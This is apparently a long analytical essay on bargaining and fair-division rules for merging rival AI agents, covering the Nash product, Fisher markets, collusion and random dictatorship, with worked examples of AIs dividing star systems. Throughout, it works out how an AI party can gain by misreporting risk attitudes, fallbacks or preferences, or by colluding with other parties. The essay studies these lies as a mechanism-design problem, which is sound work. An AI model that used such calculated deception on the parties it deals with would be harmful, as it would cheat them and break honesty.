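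The logarithm of the weighted product x^0.6 (1 − x)^0.4 is largest when 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), so x = 0.6. Kıbrıs notes that weighted Nash rules are the only ones that satisfy all of Nash's conditions except symmetry.

If war is the alternative, the exponents determine only how the parties split what they save by avoiding it. In the earlier example, war was worth 0.54 to the paperclip AI and 0.36 to the thumbtack AI, and it destroyed a tenth of the resource. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 split that tenth into 0.06 and 0.04, so the AIs end up with 0.60 and 0.40. Equal exponents would give them 0.59 and 0.41, since the paperclip AI's fallback already reflects most of its advantage. But with equal exponents, an AI could gain by appearing as two parties.

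### Claiming to be less cautious

Suppose the parties have equal exponents and get nothing if they disagree, and their reported utilities are xᵃ and (1 − x)ᵇ. The product is largest when a/x = b/(1 − x), which gives the first party a share of

x = a/(a + b).

The powers a and b describe shape, so they affect the result even though scale doesn't. Two parties with square-root utility (a = b = 1/2) get half each. If one claims linear utility (a = 1), it gets two thirds. Its true utility rises from 0.71 to 0.82, and its rival's falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

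The next table shows what a party with square-root utility gets from various reports.

| Report | Share against a linear rival | Share against an honest square-root rival |
|---|---|---|
| √x (honest) | 33% | 50% |
| 10√x | 33% | 50% |
| Linear | 50% | 67% |
| Satisfied at 90% | 50% | 67% |
| Satisfied at 40% | 40% | 40% |

False satiation, the best lie on the range scale, gives no advantage under the Nash product. A party that claims to be fully satisfied by a share c reports a utility of x/c for shares x up to c. Rescaling a utility doesn't change the outcome, so dividing by c has no effect, and the party does no better than if it had claimed linear utility. Against a linear rival, it gets c or one half, whichever is smaller.

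The reason caution is costly appears in the condition for the largest product, which Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, write as

u′(x)/u(x) = −v′(x)/v(x),

where u and v are the two parties' utilities when the first party's share is x. Each side of the equation measures how much risk of a breakdown a party would accept for a slightly larger share. Suppose both parties hold half and each considers demanding another 1% of the resource. A party with linear utility would accept a chance of up to about 2% that the demand ends the talks and leaves it with nothing. A party with square-root utility would accept only about 1%. The Nash rule moves resources towards the party that would accept the greater risk, until the two are equal.

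Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, a party gains when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. A party can therefore gain by claiming to be less risk-averse than it is.

### The best claim with diminishing or constant returns

Suppose for now that agents can't report increasing returns. If a reported utility function starts at 0, its slope at x can't exceed its average slope up to x. This means u′(x)/u(x) is at most 1/x, and a linear function reaches this limit everywhere. So reporting linear utility is best, whatever the rival reports. It also secures at least half of the resource, because the rival's side of the equation can't exceed 1/(1 − x).

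Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established this result for a single good. Reporting the least concave utility is a dominant strategy, so both parties claim linear utility and each gets half. The equal-income market that Sobel found among the equilibria of such games also gives an equal division when there is only one good. With several goods, parties can also misreport which bundles they prefer, and Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, notes that no dominant strategy then exists.

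If two parties with square-root utility both lie, they get the same result as if both had been honest, provided they divide the resource instead of tossing a coin for it. But when their true attitudes to risk differ, lying favours the more cautious party. An honest square-root party gets a third of the resource against a linear rival. If it claims linear utility, it gets half, and its rival cannot do better by lying in return. Gómez considers this a bias in the procedure, since the party with the most to misrepresent gains the most.

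An honest party can lose a large share to a party that claims linear utility and still be fairly content. If the honest party's utility is the tenth root of its share, it gets only 1/11 of the resource (9%), but this gives it 79% of its maximum utility.

Rausser and Simon show that whether caution weakens a bargainer depends on how the bargainer feels about bad outcomes, including a breakdown of talks. They prove that one bargainer can be more risk-averse than another about every gamble that avoids the worst outcomes and still do better against every opponent.

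This allows a lie that is hard to catch. Suppose a party with square-root utility faces a rival with linear utility. For shares above a tenth of the resource, it reports its true curve, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. Below a tenth, it reports a straight line that joins the curve smoothly. Its choices among gambles that guarantee it at least a tenth could not expose the lie. Yet its share rises from 33% to 40%, because the straight line makes the first tenth look less valuable, so the party seems more willing to risk losing everything.

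### Claiming increasing returns

If the parties may report any increasing function, a liar can report a high power, such as a utility of x¹⁰ against a rival's linear utility. If the child must choose a definite division, the formula gives the liar 10/11 of the resource, or about 91%.

Allowing lotteries removes this advantage. An agent with utility x¹⁰ would much rather have an even chance of everything than half for certain, which it values at less than a thousandth of the whole. The linear rival is indifferent between the two. A fair coin toss for the whole resource gives each a reported utility of 1/2, so the product is 1/4, compared with about 0.035 for the 91% division, and the rule selects the toss. If the liar's true utility is the square root of its share, the toss is worth 0.50 to it. An honest report would have given it a third for certain, worth 0.58, and a linear claim would have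 given it half, worth 0.71.

The same exaggeration does no better against an honest square-root rival. The liar gets 99.7% of the resource with 53% probability and nothing otherwise. This is worth 0.53 to the liar, compared with 0.71 for honesty.

A more careful liar claims just enough increasing returns to cancel the rival's diminishing returns. Against an honest square-root rival, it reports 1 − √(1 − x). The two reported utilities then add up to 1 for every division, so the frontier is a straight line and the Nash point gives each party a reported utility of 1/2. The rival reaches 1/2 with a quarter of the resource, which leaves the liar three quarters, more than the two thirds it would get from a linear claim. A fair coin toss for the whole resource would give the same reported utilities, so the liar should curve its report slightly less, which gives the definite division a higher Nash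 product than the toss. The liar can't hold the rival to a definite share below a quarter, because the rival is guaranteed half of its maximum utility.

Gómez studies a version of this game in which the parties toss a coin for everything whenever the reported frontier has a dent in it. There is no longer a single best report, and any efficient division that both parties truly like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium. For two square-root parties, this includes every division from 25–75 to 75–25. Moving first becomes an advantage because a party that commits to a report is in effect making a demand, which its rival can only accept or face the coin toss. AIs that could prove they had fixed their reports might therefore race to commit first.

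### Lying about the fallback

The guarantee of half depends on a correct disagreement point, and a party can lie about that too. Suppose two linear parties would really get nothing without a merger, but one claims that it would get t. The parties then maximise (x − t)(1 − x), which gives the liar

x = (1 + t)/2.

An agent that falsely claims 0.5 gets 75% of the resource, and one that claims 0.9 gets 95%. No claim about the utility function did as well against a rival with linear utility.

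If the rival also claims a fallback, s, the first party's share becomes (1 + t − s)/2, so equal exaggerations cancel. But if t + s exceeds 1, no division seems to benefit both parties, and the merger fails. Each party wants to claim as much as it can without making the merger fail, which is difficult if neither knows what the other will claim.

When the fallback is a war, a party gains more by changing its rival's estimate of the odds than by exaggerating only its own fallback. In the earlier example, with equal exponents, the paperclip AI gets 0.59. If it overstates only its own fallback, by 0.09, it gets 0.635. If it persuades the thumbtack AI that the paperclip AI's chance of winning is 70% instead of 60%, its own fallback rises by 0.09 and the thumbtack AI's falls by 0.09, so it gets 0.68.

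Risk aversion usually worsens a party's outcome under the Nash product, but fallbacks also create exceptions. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a party worse off than if it had refused. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms to compensate it for the risk.

Suppose an AI that owns 1 unit can stake it on a joint project with a linear partner that owns nothing. The project is equally likely to yield 9 units or nothing. The Nash rule gives the AI 5.5 of the 9 units if it reports linear utility and about 6.4 if it reports square-root utility. An AI entering a risky merger from a strong position might therefore pretend to be more risk-averse than it is. Osborne found another exception in a model of bargaining as a war of attrition, where a party may also want to exaggerate its risk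 aversion.

### Satiable parties and the timing of the bargain

A party that really is easy to satisfy loses almost nothing by being honest. When the earlier satiable AI, with utility 1 − e⁻ˣ, and its linear rival divide 1,000 units, the product (1 − e⁻ˣ)(1,000 − x) is largest when the satiable AI gets about 6.9 units. This is almost the same division as on the range scale, and it again gives the satiable AI 99.9% of its maximum utility. By claiming linear utility, it could get 500 units, but its true utility would rise by only 0.1% of the maximum. The Nash product gives this result without anyone having to choose a suitable weight, which the weighted sum required.

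Few parties are this simple, and the same party may look satiable at one time and insatiable at another. Forethought says in *Convergence and Compromise* that Nash bargaining today could give many people most of what they want through goods whose added value falls quickly as they get more. Once those people were very rich, further goods would have roughly linear value to them, and satisfying them would take far more resources.

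Suppose a party with utility ln(1 + x) + 0.001x divides 1,000 units with a rival whose utility is linear. If the party starts with nothing, it gets about 179. If it already owns a million units that it would keep with or without a deal, its utility is almost exactly linear over the next 1,000, and it gets 500. A party that expects to grow rich anyway can therefore gain by delaying the bargain, even if it always reports its utility honestly.

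Timing also matters when the parties face uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss will decide what a merger of two linear AIs produces, and neither gets anything without the merger. On heads, they have one unit to divide. On tails, the first AI gets a fixed 1 unit and the second a fixed 10. If they bargain after the toss, they divide the unit evenly, and their expected gains are 0.75 and 5.25. If they bargain beforehand, the Nash rule gives the whole unit to the first AI, because its expected gain is smaller and the unit increases it by a larger proportion. The expected gains are then 1 and 5, so the first AI prefers to bargain before the toss and the second prefers to wait.

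A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids this problem. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that a Pareto-optimal rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition. One can interpret this condition as a requirement about choosing before or after uncertainty resolves. A weaker condition, combined with contraction independence, also allows egalitarian rules, but not Nash's.

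### Geometric averaging and its critics

Some writers on LessWrong want agents to keep maximising a product after the bargain is over. They call the approach geometric rationality, after the geometric average, which raises each number to a weight and multiplies the results. The weights add up to 1, and when they are equal, maximising the geometric average of the parties' gains is the same as maximising the Nash product.

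Advocates of the geometric average mainly argue that a weighted sum never favours dividing a resource between parties with linear utility, while an agent that maximises a geometric average would divide $100 between them in proportion to their weights. Small changes in the weights would then change the division only slightly. Some advocates read Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result because a group that satisfies its conditions can't represent a negotiated compromise over linear trade-offs.

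A second argument is meant to reconcile utilitarians, who maximise the total, with egalitarians, who maximise the utility of whoever has least. The two usually disagree, and both need a way to compare people's units. But if we choose the units so that everyone's gain is 1 at the agreement with the largest product, that agreement also has the largest total. It is also the best one for the worst-off party, since any agreement that gave everyone more than 1 would have a larger total. This doesn't show that the units are morally correct, because we chose them after finding the answer, to make the two views agree.

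Critics object that an agent that maximises the product of expected utilities violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose it has one hat to give to Alice or Bob, who each value having the hat at 1 and not having it at 0. Giving the hat to either of them yields a product of 0, while a fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of 1/2, for a product of 1/4. The agent therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible outcomes, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. If Alice wins, the product falls to 0, and an agent that looks only at the future would want to toss again. One critic accepts the Nash rule as a procedure for collective decisions but denies that it can describe a group's preferences.

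I find the critic's distinction persuasive for mergers. The parties want a fair compromise when they make the agreement, but they also want a child that carries it out without reconsidering it after each coin flip.

### Turning the product back into a sum

The parties can have both by using the Nash rule once, to choose a point on the frontier, and then building a child that maximises a weighted sum. Each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain at the chosen point. Near that point, a small change alters the logarithm of the product by

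(change in u₁)/(gain of party 1) + (change in u₂)/(gain of party 2).

No available change makes this positive, because the product is already at its maximum. The chosen point therefore also maximises the sum with those weights.

When a square-root party bargains with a linear one, they get 1/3 and 2/3 of the resource. Their gains are 0.577 and 0.667, so their weights are 1.732 and 1.5. The child maximises

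1.732√x + 1.5(1 − x),

and this is largest at x = 1/3, as intended. If the first party had reported 10√x, its gain would have been 5.77 and its weight 0.1732, and the child would have behaved in the same way. The weights adjust to cancel any change of units.

The method fails to settle the division when the frontier is flat. Two linear parties with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 have gains of 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each party's exponent by its gain gives both a weight of 1, so the child is indifferent between all divisions. Two cautious parties that have both claimed linear utility have the same problem. They need to write the division into the agreement rather than settle it by a coin toss, which both would dislike.

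The child's weights also protect a party only against choices that the parties considered when they bargained. In the example with 1,000 units, the satiable AI gains 0.999 and the linear AI gains 993, so the satiable AI's weight is about 994 times as large. If the child later discovers the earlier bet, with a 1% chance of a million units and a 99% chance of nothing, it again stakes everything, and the satiable AI's expected utility falls to about 0.01. If the parties had known about the bet while bargaining, the Nash rule would have selected a lottery with a 45% chance of taking it, leaving the satiable AI with an expected utility of about 0.55.

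## How much misreporting gains under the Nash rule with many goods

When a merger divides a single resource, a party can lie about how its utility rises with the amount it gets. When the merger divides matter, energy and particular star systems, a party can also lie about which of these it wants most. Economists have worked out how much a party can gain from such lies, mostly by treating the Nash rule as a kind of market.

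### Budgets and prices

A Fisher market works like the imaginary equal-income market in Sobel's result, except that the parties' budgets may differ. In equilibrium, prices again make purchases match the supply. The parties can report their utility functions and let the child calculate the prices and bundles, so nobody has to trade.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive ratio*, study three standard types of utility function. For x units of matter and y units of energy, they look like this:

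| Type | Utility | What the party wants | Most a lone liar can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ax + by | Either good, since one replaces the other at a fixed rate | A factor just under 2 |
| Cobb–Douglas | x^α × y^(1−α) | A mix; it spends a fraction α of its budget on matter at any prices | A factor of e^(1/e), about 1.445 |
| Leontief | the smaller of x/a and y/b | Fixed proportions, as with left and right shoes | A factor just under 2 |

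The last column gives the incentive ratio, the largest factor by which misreporting can raise one party's true utility while everyone else's reports stay the same. The limits for the first two types come from *Incentive ratios of Fisher markets* (2012).

With all three types, doubling the amount of every good doubles utility. For such functions, the market equilibrium is also the division that maximises the Nash product with the budgets as exponents, so budgets of 0.6 and 0.4 play the same role as the exponents in the earlier 60 to 40 bargain. The restriction to these types also rules out the lie that gained the most with one resource, claiming to be less cautious than one is, and leaves only lies about the preferred mix of goods. If there were only one good, every report of these types would lead to a division in proportion to the budgets.

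### Hiding what one wants

One of Chen and colleagues' examples comes close to the limit for linear utilities. Suppose two AIs divide a star system and a stock of matter, and the first has a tenth of the total budget. The first AI values the star system at 0.1 and all the matter at 0.9. The second values them at 0.01 and 0.99.

If both AIs report honestly, the star system costs 0.1 and the matter costs 0.9. The first AI spends its whole budget on the star system and gets a utility of 0.1, while the second buys all the matter.

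Now suppose the first AI claims to have the same values as its rival. The price of the star system drops to 0.01 and the price of the matter rises to 0.99. The first AI buys the star system for 0.01 and spends the other 0.09 on 9.1% of the matter. Its true utility is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.091, or about 0.182, which is 82% more than honesty gave it. (With identical reports, the star system could go to either side. The first AI can settle this in its own favour by claiming a value of 0.011 instead of 0.01, at almost no cost.)

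The lie works because the first AI was the only serious bidder for the star system, so its own report set the price. With a smaller budget and more lopsided values, the gain approaches a factor of 2.

Lying gains much less in more ordinary cases. Take two AIs with equal budgets and Cobb–Douglas utilities. The first has exponents of 1/4 for matter and 3/4 for energy, and the second has the reverse. Honest reports give the first AI 25% of the matter and 75% of the energy. If it claims to want both equally, it gets 40% and 67%, and its true utility rises by 3%. Its best report, an exponent of 5/12 for matter, gains just under 4%.

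### Why a lone liar can't do better than double

Chen and colleagues prove the limit for linear utilities by valuing the liar's new bundle at the old, honest prices. Divide the goods into those that the lie made cheaper and the rest. The honest parties now spend at least as much on the cheaper goods as before, so the liar's holding of those goods, at the old prices, is worth no more than it was before, which was at most its budget. The liar's holding of the other goods is also worth at most its budget at the old prices, because it spent no more than that on them at the new prices, which are at least as high. The whole bundle would cost at most two budgets at the old prices, and doubling a budget can at most double utility. In the star system example, the new bundle would have cost 1.82 budgets.

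The limit on what a party can gain by misreporting is lower when it has a larger share of the total budget. With linear utilities, misreporting can multiply a party's utility by at most 2 minus that share, so if two equally powerful AIs each have half the budget, either can gain at most 50%.

The number e^(1/e) comes from a liar shifting nearly all its claimed spending to one good. If its true exponent for that good is α, the shift gets it at most 1/α times as much of the good, which multiplies its utility by at most (1/α)^α. This bound is largest when α is 1/e, or about 0.37. To reach the limit, the liar must also keep nearly all of the other good while spending almost nothing on it, which is possible only if nobody else wants it much.

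Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove a far more general bound in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. In their model, voters divide a shared budget among projects. Under the Nash rule, no voter can more than double its utility by lying, even if voters may report any concave utility functions. A merger fits this model if we treat each possible outcome as a project and its share of the budget as its probability. Expected utility is linear in probabilities, and linear functions are concave, so the bound holds even if someone claims increasing returns. It applies only if lotteries are available, utility is measured from the disagreement point, and nobody may fall below that point.

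Aziz and colleagues' theorem implies that a party can at most double its gain by lying. For two parties, this already follows from the earlier guarantee that an honest party gets at least half of its largest possible gain. For a hundred equal parties, that kind of guarantee would secure only a hundredth of the largest possible gain, which by itself would not rule out a liar multiplying its gain by a hundred.

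Their proof expresses each party's utility as a multiple of what it gets when all are honest. Because the honest outcome maximises the product of utilities, these multiples can't average more than 1 in any other outcome. If one of n parties lies and its multiple is above 2, the others' multiples must average less than 1 − 1/(n − 1), so their product is below 1/e, about 37%. But adding a party to the merger, whatever it reports, never reduces the product of the others' utilities below 1/e of what it would be without that party. So the liar's multiple can't be above 2.

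Aziz and colleagues also show that every efficient rule that meets a mild standard of fairness to groups and a few symmetry conditions lets some voter come arbitrarily close to doubling its utility by misreporting, so no such rule can improve on the factor of 2. Some rules allow much larger gains. If the rule puts the worst-off voter first, the possible gain grows in proportion to the number of projects. In simulations of the Nash rule, some voter could gain by lying in almost every case, but the gains were never substantial.

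*The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) extends the factor-of-2 limit to a resource whose value varies from place to place, as a stretch of land might. A party dividing such a resource can also misreport where the valuable regions begin and end. For two parties, the paper offers a different rule that limits the gain from misreporting to a third and leaves neither party preferring the other's share.

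Chen and colleagues consider these limits small enough that most people wouldn't bother to lie, because it is hard to learn everybody's preferences and compute the best report. In their simulated markets, with 10 to 30 buyers and 10 to 100 goods, the best of a thousand random lies never gained more than 15%. I find this only mildly reassuring for AI mergers. A random lie works much less well than a calculated one, and an AI bargaining over galaxies could find the calculation worthwhile for a gain of 1%. *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2016) gives a better reason for reassurance. It shows that a liar's possible gain shrinks towards zero as the largest share it can get of any good falls. This protects a merger of thousands, but not necessarily a merger of two, where each side may well get most of some good.

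### Where the market and the Nash product part ways

The market and the Nash product can give different allocations when an AI values each additional unit of a good less as it gets more, and an AI can then gain without limit by lying in the market. In a case that Chen and colleagues construct, the first AI has 20% of the total budget and values the full supply of each good, matter and energy, at 1/2. The second AI values energy at a rate of 9 until it has eight ninths of the supply, and at a rate of 1 after that. It always values matter at a rate of 1.

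If both AIs are honest, matter and energy have the same price, and the first AI can buy a fifth of the total, for a utility of 0.2. If it instead claims to value energy nine times as much as matter, the price of matter falls to a ninth of the price of energy. The second AI then spends its whole budget on energy, and the first gets all the matter and a ninth of the energy, for a true utility of 0.56. As the first AI's budget shrinks, the factor by which misreporting multiplies its utility grows without limit.

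Maximising the Nash product directly, with exponents of 0.2 and 0.8, would have given the first AI the same 0.56 for an honest report. The market gave it less because prices depend on what the second AI would pay for a little more, not on how close that AI already is to being satisfied. If some parties are satiable, the child should maximise the product directly instead of simulating a market.

### When several parties lie

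An incentive ratio is calculated by assuming that only the liar's report changes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, drop this assumption for parties that plan their lies together. Suppose 20 AIs with linear utilities divide 20 star systems. Two of the AIs can use every system equally well, while the other 18 have no use for two of the systems. If all the AIs report honestly, each gets the equivalent of one system.

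Now the two flexible AIs claim that the two unpopular systems are almost worthless to them. They still get both, because nobody else wants them, and each AI also gets a twentieth of each of the other 18 systems. Each can therefore end up with 1.9 systems, or one can get 2.8 while the other keeps 1. Huang and colleagues prove that no coalition can more than double every member's utility at once, but one member of a coalition of c can multiply its utility by almost c + 1 without any other member losing.

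Parties can also lie independently, each responding to the others. In one of Chen and colleagues' Leontief examples, the first AI has two thirds of the budget and needs two units of matter for each unit of energy. The second has one third and needs one unit of matter for every two of energy. Their honest reports complement each other exactly.

| Reports | First AI's true utility | Second AI's true utility |
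|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 1 |
| First claims to need 5 units of matter for every 4 of energy | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Both claim to need equal amounts | 1 | 0.5 |

The lie in the second row makes energy look scarcer than it is. The first AI gets five sixths of the matter and two thirds of the energy, and it leaves a quarter of all the energy unused. In the third row, where neither AI can do better by changing only its own report, the second AI has lost half its utility and the first has gained nothing.

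Brânzei, Chen and colleagues prove in *The Fisher Market Game* that claiming to need equal amounts of everything is always an equilibrium for Leontief parties, and that no equilibrium leaves any of them better off than honesty would. Linear parties, by contrast, have an equilibrium in which everyone lies and gets the same utility as if all had been honest, as long as they can agree on a favourable division whenever more than one would clear the market.

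The paper also compares total utility in the worst equilibrium with the highest possible total. With n parties, the worst equilibrium may achieve only about 1/n of that total for Leontief utilities and about 1/√n for Cobb–Douglas, with linear utilities somewhere in between. These comparisons require utilities to be on a common scale, and without one the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Losses this large can occur even when every party reports honestly. In the example behind the 1/√n figure, ten specialists each want a different one of ten goods, and a hundred generalists value all ten equally. The market gives everyone an equal budget, and total utility is about 1.8 even if nobody lies. Giving each good to its specialist would produce 10. Most of the loss in this example comes from the requirement that all 110 parties get a share.

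The Nash product is a fairer measure of a rule that aims to maximise it. In *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) measure the geometric average of the parties' utilities. With linear utilities, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible average, but with Leontief utilities the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of parties. Each party still gets at least its budget share of the utility it would get from owning everything, so a party with 40% of the budget gets at least 40% of its maximum.

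The same paper finds that an older procedure, the Trading Post, is much less vulnerable to manipulation. Each party divides its budget among the goods, without reporting preferences, and receives a share of each good equal to its share of the spending on it. For any concave utilities, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best average, and a version for Leontief utilities can get arbitrarily close to it. A party at a Trading Post can influence a good's price only by spending on that good, whereas in a Fisher market it can move the price of a good that it ends up not buying.

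### Parties that bring goods instead of budgets

A Fisher market fixes budgets in advance, but in an exchange economy each party's budget is what the goods it brings are worth at the equilibrium prices. A lie that moves prices therefore changes both the liar's wealth and what that wealth can buy. Polak (2018), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, shows that the incentive ratio in such economies has no upper limit for any of the three utility types.

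Polak's examples are fragile. In the Leontief example, the supposed lie is identical to the truth, so the gain comes from comparing a bad equilibrium with a good one for the same reports. In the Cobb–Douglas example, the liar must claim no interest in one of the goods. If it admitted any interest in that good, it would gain at most 41%.

With a small change to the Leontief example, though, a real lie can gain an enormous amount. Suppose the first AI owns 99% of the matter and 1% of the energy, and the second owns the rest. The second needs equal amounts of both, while the first needs 1.01 units of energy for each unit of matter. Together they want slightly more energy than matter, so some matter is left over and its price is zero. The first AI's matter is therefore worthless, and it can buy only 1% of the energy.

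If the first AI claims the reverse, that it needs 1.01 units of matter for each unit of energy, matter becomes scarce and energy is in surplus. The first AI now gets 99% of the matter and 98% of the energy. Its true utility rises from about 0.01 to 0.97, and the second AI's falls from 0.99 to 0.01. With more lopsided holdings, misreporting could multiply the first AI's utility by an arbitrarily large factor.

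Polak proves that if each Cobb–Douglas party starts with at least a little of every good and somebody wants each good, the limit is 1.445 for two goods and at most the number of goods when there are more. In one example with three goods, a liar gains 50%. This condition doesn't protect the Leontief parties above, who also own some of every good.

Two AIs that meet as rivals will usually hold different things. If the merger sets their shares by the market value of those holdings, each has a strong reason to exaggerate the scarcity of what it owns. They can avoid this by agreeing on budgets before anyone reports preferences, for instance by basing them on each AI's odds of winning a war. They could also use the holdings only as fallbacks in the Nash product. In the example, honest reports would then give each AI a utility of about 0.5. If lotteries were available, no lie about preferences could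 more than double either AI's gain from the merger.

### Goods that nobody can split

The strongest evidence against the Nash rule concerns indivisible goods. Psomas and Verma (2022) prove in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* that every rule that always chooses an allocation of whole items with the largest Nash product is obviously manipulable, even if it breaks ties at random. A rule is obviously manipulable if some lie improves either the worst or the best possible outcome for a party that knows nothing about what the others will report.

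In Psomas and Verma's example, three parties divide four items, which are worth 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9 to the first party. If it reports these values, it might get only the third item, worth 2. This happens if the second party wants only the second item and the third party reports 2 for the first item, 1 for the fourth and 0 for the other two. If the first party instead reports 2, 2, 1 and 1 against the same opponents, it gets the third and fourth items, whose true value to it is 2.9. Psomas and Verma show that this report always gets it at least 2.9, whatever the others report.

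Maximising the sum of utilities can pass the same test. If each party's values must add up to 1, there are at least three parties, and the rule breaks ties suitably, no lie improves a party's worst or best case. At worst, an honest party gets nothing, because the others might outbid it on every item, and no report can prevent that. At best, it gets everything except its least favourite item, and no lie could get it more.

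The sum also fails this test with two parties, so it has no advantage here when two AIs merge. Suppose a party values two items at 0.7 and 0.3. If it reports honestly and a rival reports 0.8 for the first item, it gets only the second, worth 0.3. If it instead reports 1 and 0, it either wins the first item, worth 0.7, or ties for it, and an even chance of 0.7 is worth 0.35.

Adding utilities without a common scale passes the test for any number of parties, because a party's worst case is always to get nothing and its best case is always to get everything. Yet under this rule a party can win every item by multiplying its values by a million. The test doesn't measure how often a lie helps or how much it gains, and it favours rules that guarantee honest parties nothing. The Nash rule fails partly because it does guarantee them something, and a lie can raise that guarantee.

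The problem also depends on the items being indivisible. Psomas and Verma show that lying can't improve a party's worst case under any rule that guarantees each of n parties at least 1/n of the value it places on everything being divided, or that much in expectation if the rule uses lotteries. They also report an earlier finding that efficient rules with this guarantee are not obviously manipulable when the parties divide a continuous resource. With equal exponents, the Nash rule is efficient and provides the guarantee, so this objection doesn't apply to AIs that can split their star systems.

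## Rules that ignore or ration claimed intensity

Under the sums and products considered so far, what a party gets depends on how strongly it claims to want things. Other rules ignore such claims or limit the total intensity each party can claim. These rules prevent many of the lies, but most also lose part of the benefit of merging.

### Fixed shares, then trade

The parties can each take an agreed share of every resource and trade afterwards. They don't report their preferences before the division, so no party can get a larger share by claiming larger stakes or linear utility. Each party can refuse any trade that would leave it worse off than keeping its share.

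In the earlier example of 100 star systems, an even split leaves each AI with 25 systems that don't suit its product. Swapping these one for one raises each AI's output from 100 units to 150.

But the paperclip AI may hold out for better terms. It can claim that all systems are equally good for paperclips, which would give it little reason to swap. The thumbtack AI gets three times as much from a suitable system as from an unsuitable one, so it would give up 25 unsuitable systems for just over 8 suitable ones. The paperclip AI would then make almost 167 units and the thumbtack AI barely more than 100. The paperclip AI gains 17 units if the bluff works and loses 50 if the talks fail.

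*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example of such bluffs preventing good trades. A seller values an object at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer values it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. All values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. They trade whenever the buyer states the higher value, at a price halfway between the two stated values. If the seller is honest, a buyer with a value of 1 expects to gain 0.25 by admitting it and 0.33 by claiming 0.6. The lie lowers the price, but it also prevents two out of five sales that would have benefited both sides. Changing the pricing formula can't solve the problem because, by a theorem of Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, no rule for this case makes honesty optimal, completes every worthwhile trade and leaves nobody worse off for taking part.

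Fixed shares also work badly when the parties have a goal in common. In the earlier example, a million people each owned a galaxy and could all gain a thousandfold by using their galaxies for a shared good. Anyone who did this alone would lose, so they need a contract. Each can then claim not to care about the shared good and leave the others to provide it.

When there are many traders, prices can replace bargaining. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, describe how Czechoslovakia privatised its state-owned firms in the early 1990s. Citizens could buy 1,000 vouchers for about $35 and use them to bid for shares in 1,491 firms, and over 90% of those eligible did so. For cases like this, Cole and colleagues propose a rule that gives each bidder part of a single item. Under this rule, bidders with linear utilities can never gain by lying about them. If demand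 for every item is high enough to absorb the budgets of at least 20 bidders, each bidder gets at least 20/21 of what the Nash rule would give it. But if two AIs were dividing 100 star systems, each would get one system instead of 50.

### Letting a random party decide

Under random dictatorship, each party names its favourite outcome, and a lottery picks the party whose favourite the child will carry out. The odds can be even or, say, 60 to 40. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that no party can gain by misreporting. A party's report matters only if the lottery picks that party, and then the honest report gets it what it wants most.

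Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that an even lottery over voters is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters equally and always selects an outcome if everyone ranks it first (Lederer 2025, *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*). Here, a rule is strategyproof only if honesty is best for a voter under every utility function that fits their ranking.

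When two AIs with linear utility divide one resource, a fair lottery over which AI decides (random dictatorship) gives each the same expected utility as an even split. But suppose each values its own favourite outcome at 1, its rival's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. The lottery then gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which is 0.4 less than the compromise. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) lists missed compromises and high variance as the faults of random dictatorships.

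Easily satisfied parties also do badly. Suppose one AI needs only 7 of 1,000 units to be completely satisfied, and the other has linear utility. The satiable AI is indifferent between all outcomes that give it at least 7 units. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) discusses a version of the lottery that uses such ties. The parties are put in a random order, the first narrows the outcomes down to its favourites, and the next chooses among those. The linear AI then gets 993 units if it comes second and 1,000 if it comes first. The satiable AI still has a 50% chance of getting nothing, although setting aside 7 units would have satisfied it.

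Lederer examines whether a rule can rely less on chance if it has to be strategyproof only for some utility functions. One such rule selects an outcome for certain when all but one voter rank it first, and otherwise picks a voter at random and selects that voter's favourite. Suppose 98 of 100 AIs want plan X, one wants Y and one wants Z. If the AI that wants Z is honest, X has a 98% chance. If it claims to prefer X, X becomes certain. Lying benefits this AI if it values X more than half as much as Z, assuming Y is worth nothing to it. The rule is therefore strategyproof only when voters like their favourite much more than their second choice, which excludes the parties most willing to compromise.

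### Trading chances for a compromise

The parties could treat their chances in the lottery as property and trade them. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) describes a voting method in which factions commit to approving a compromise if others do too. If three factions all like one option nearly as much as their own favourites, the method selects it with certainty.

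A simple version works when two AIs have opposed favourites and there is only one possible compromise. The child asks each AI whether it prefers the compromise to a fair lottery between their favourites, and adopts the compromise if both say yes. Neither AI can gain by lying, and two AIs that value the compromise at 0.9 will get it. With two possible compromises, lying can help again. Suppose one compromise is worth 0.9 to the first AI and 0.6 to the second, and the other is worth 0.6 to the first and 0.9 to the second. Each AI then has reason to claim that it prefers the lottery to the compromise that favours the other AI.

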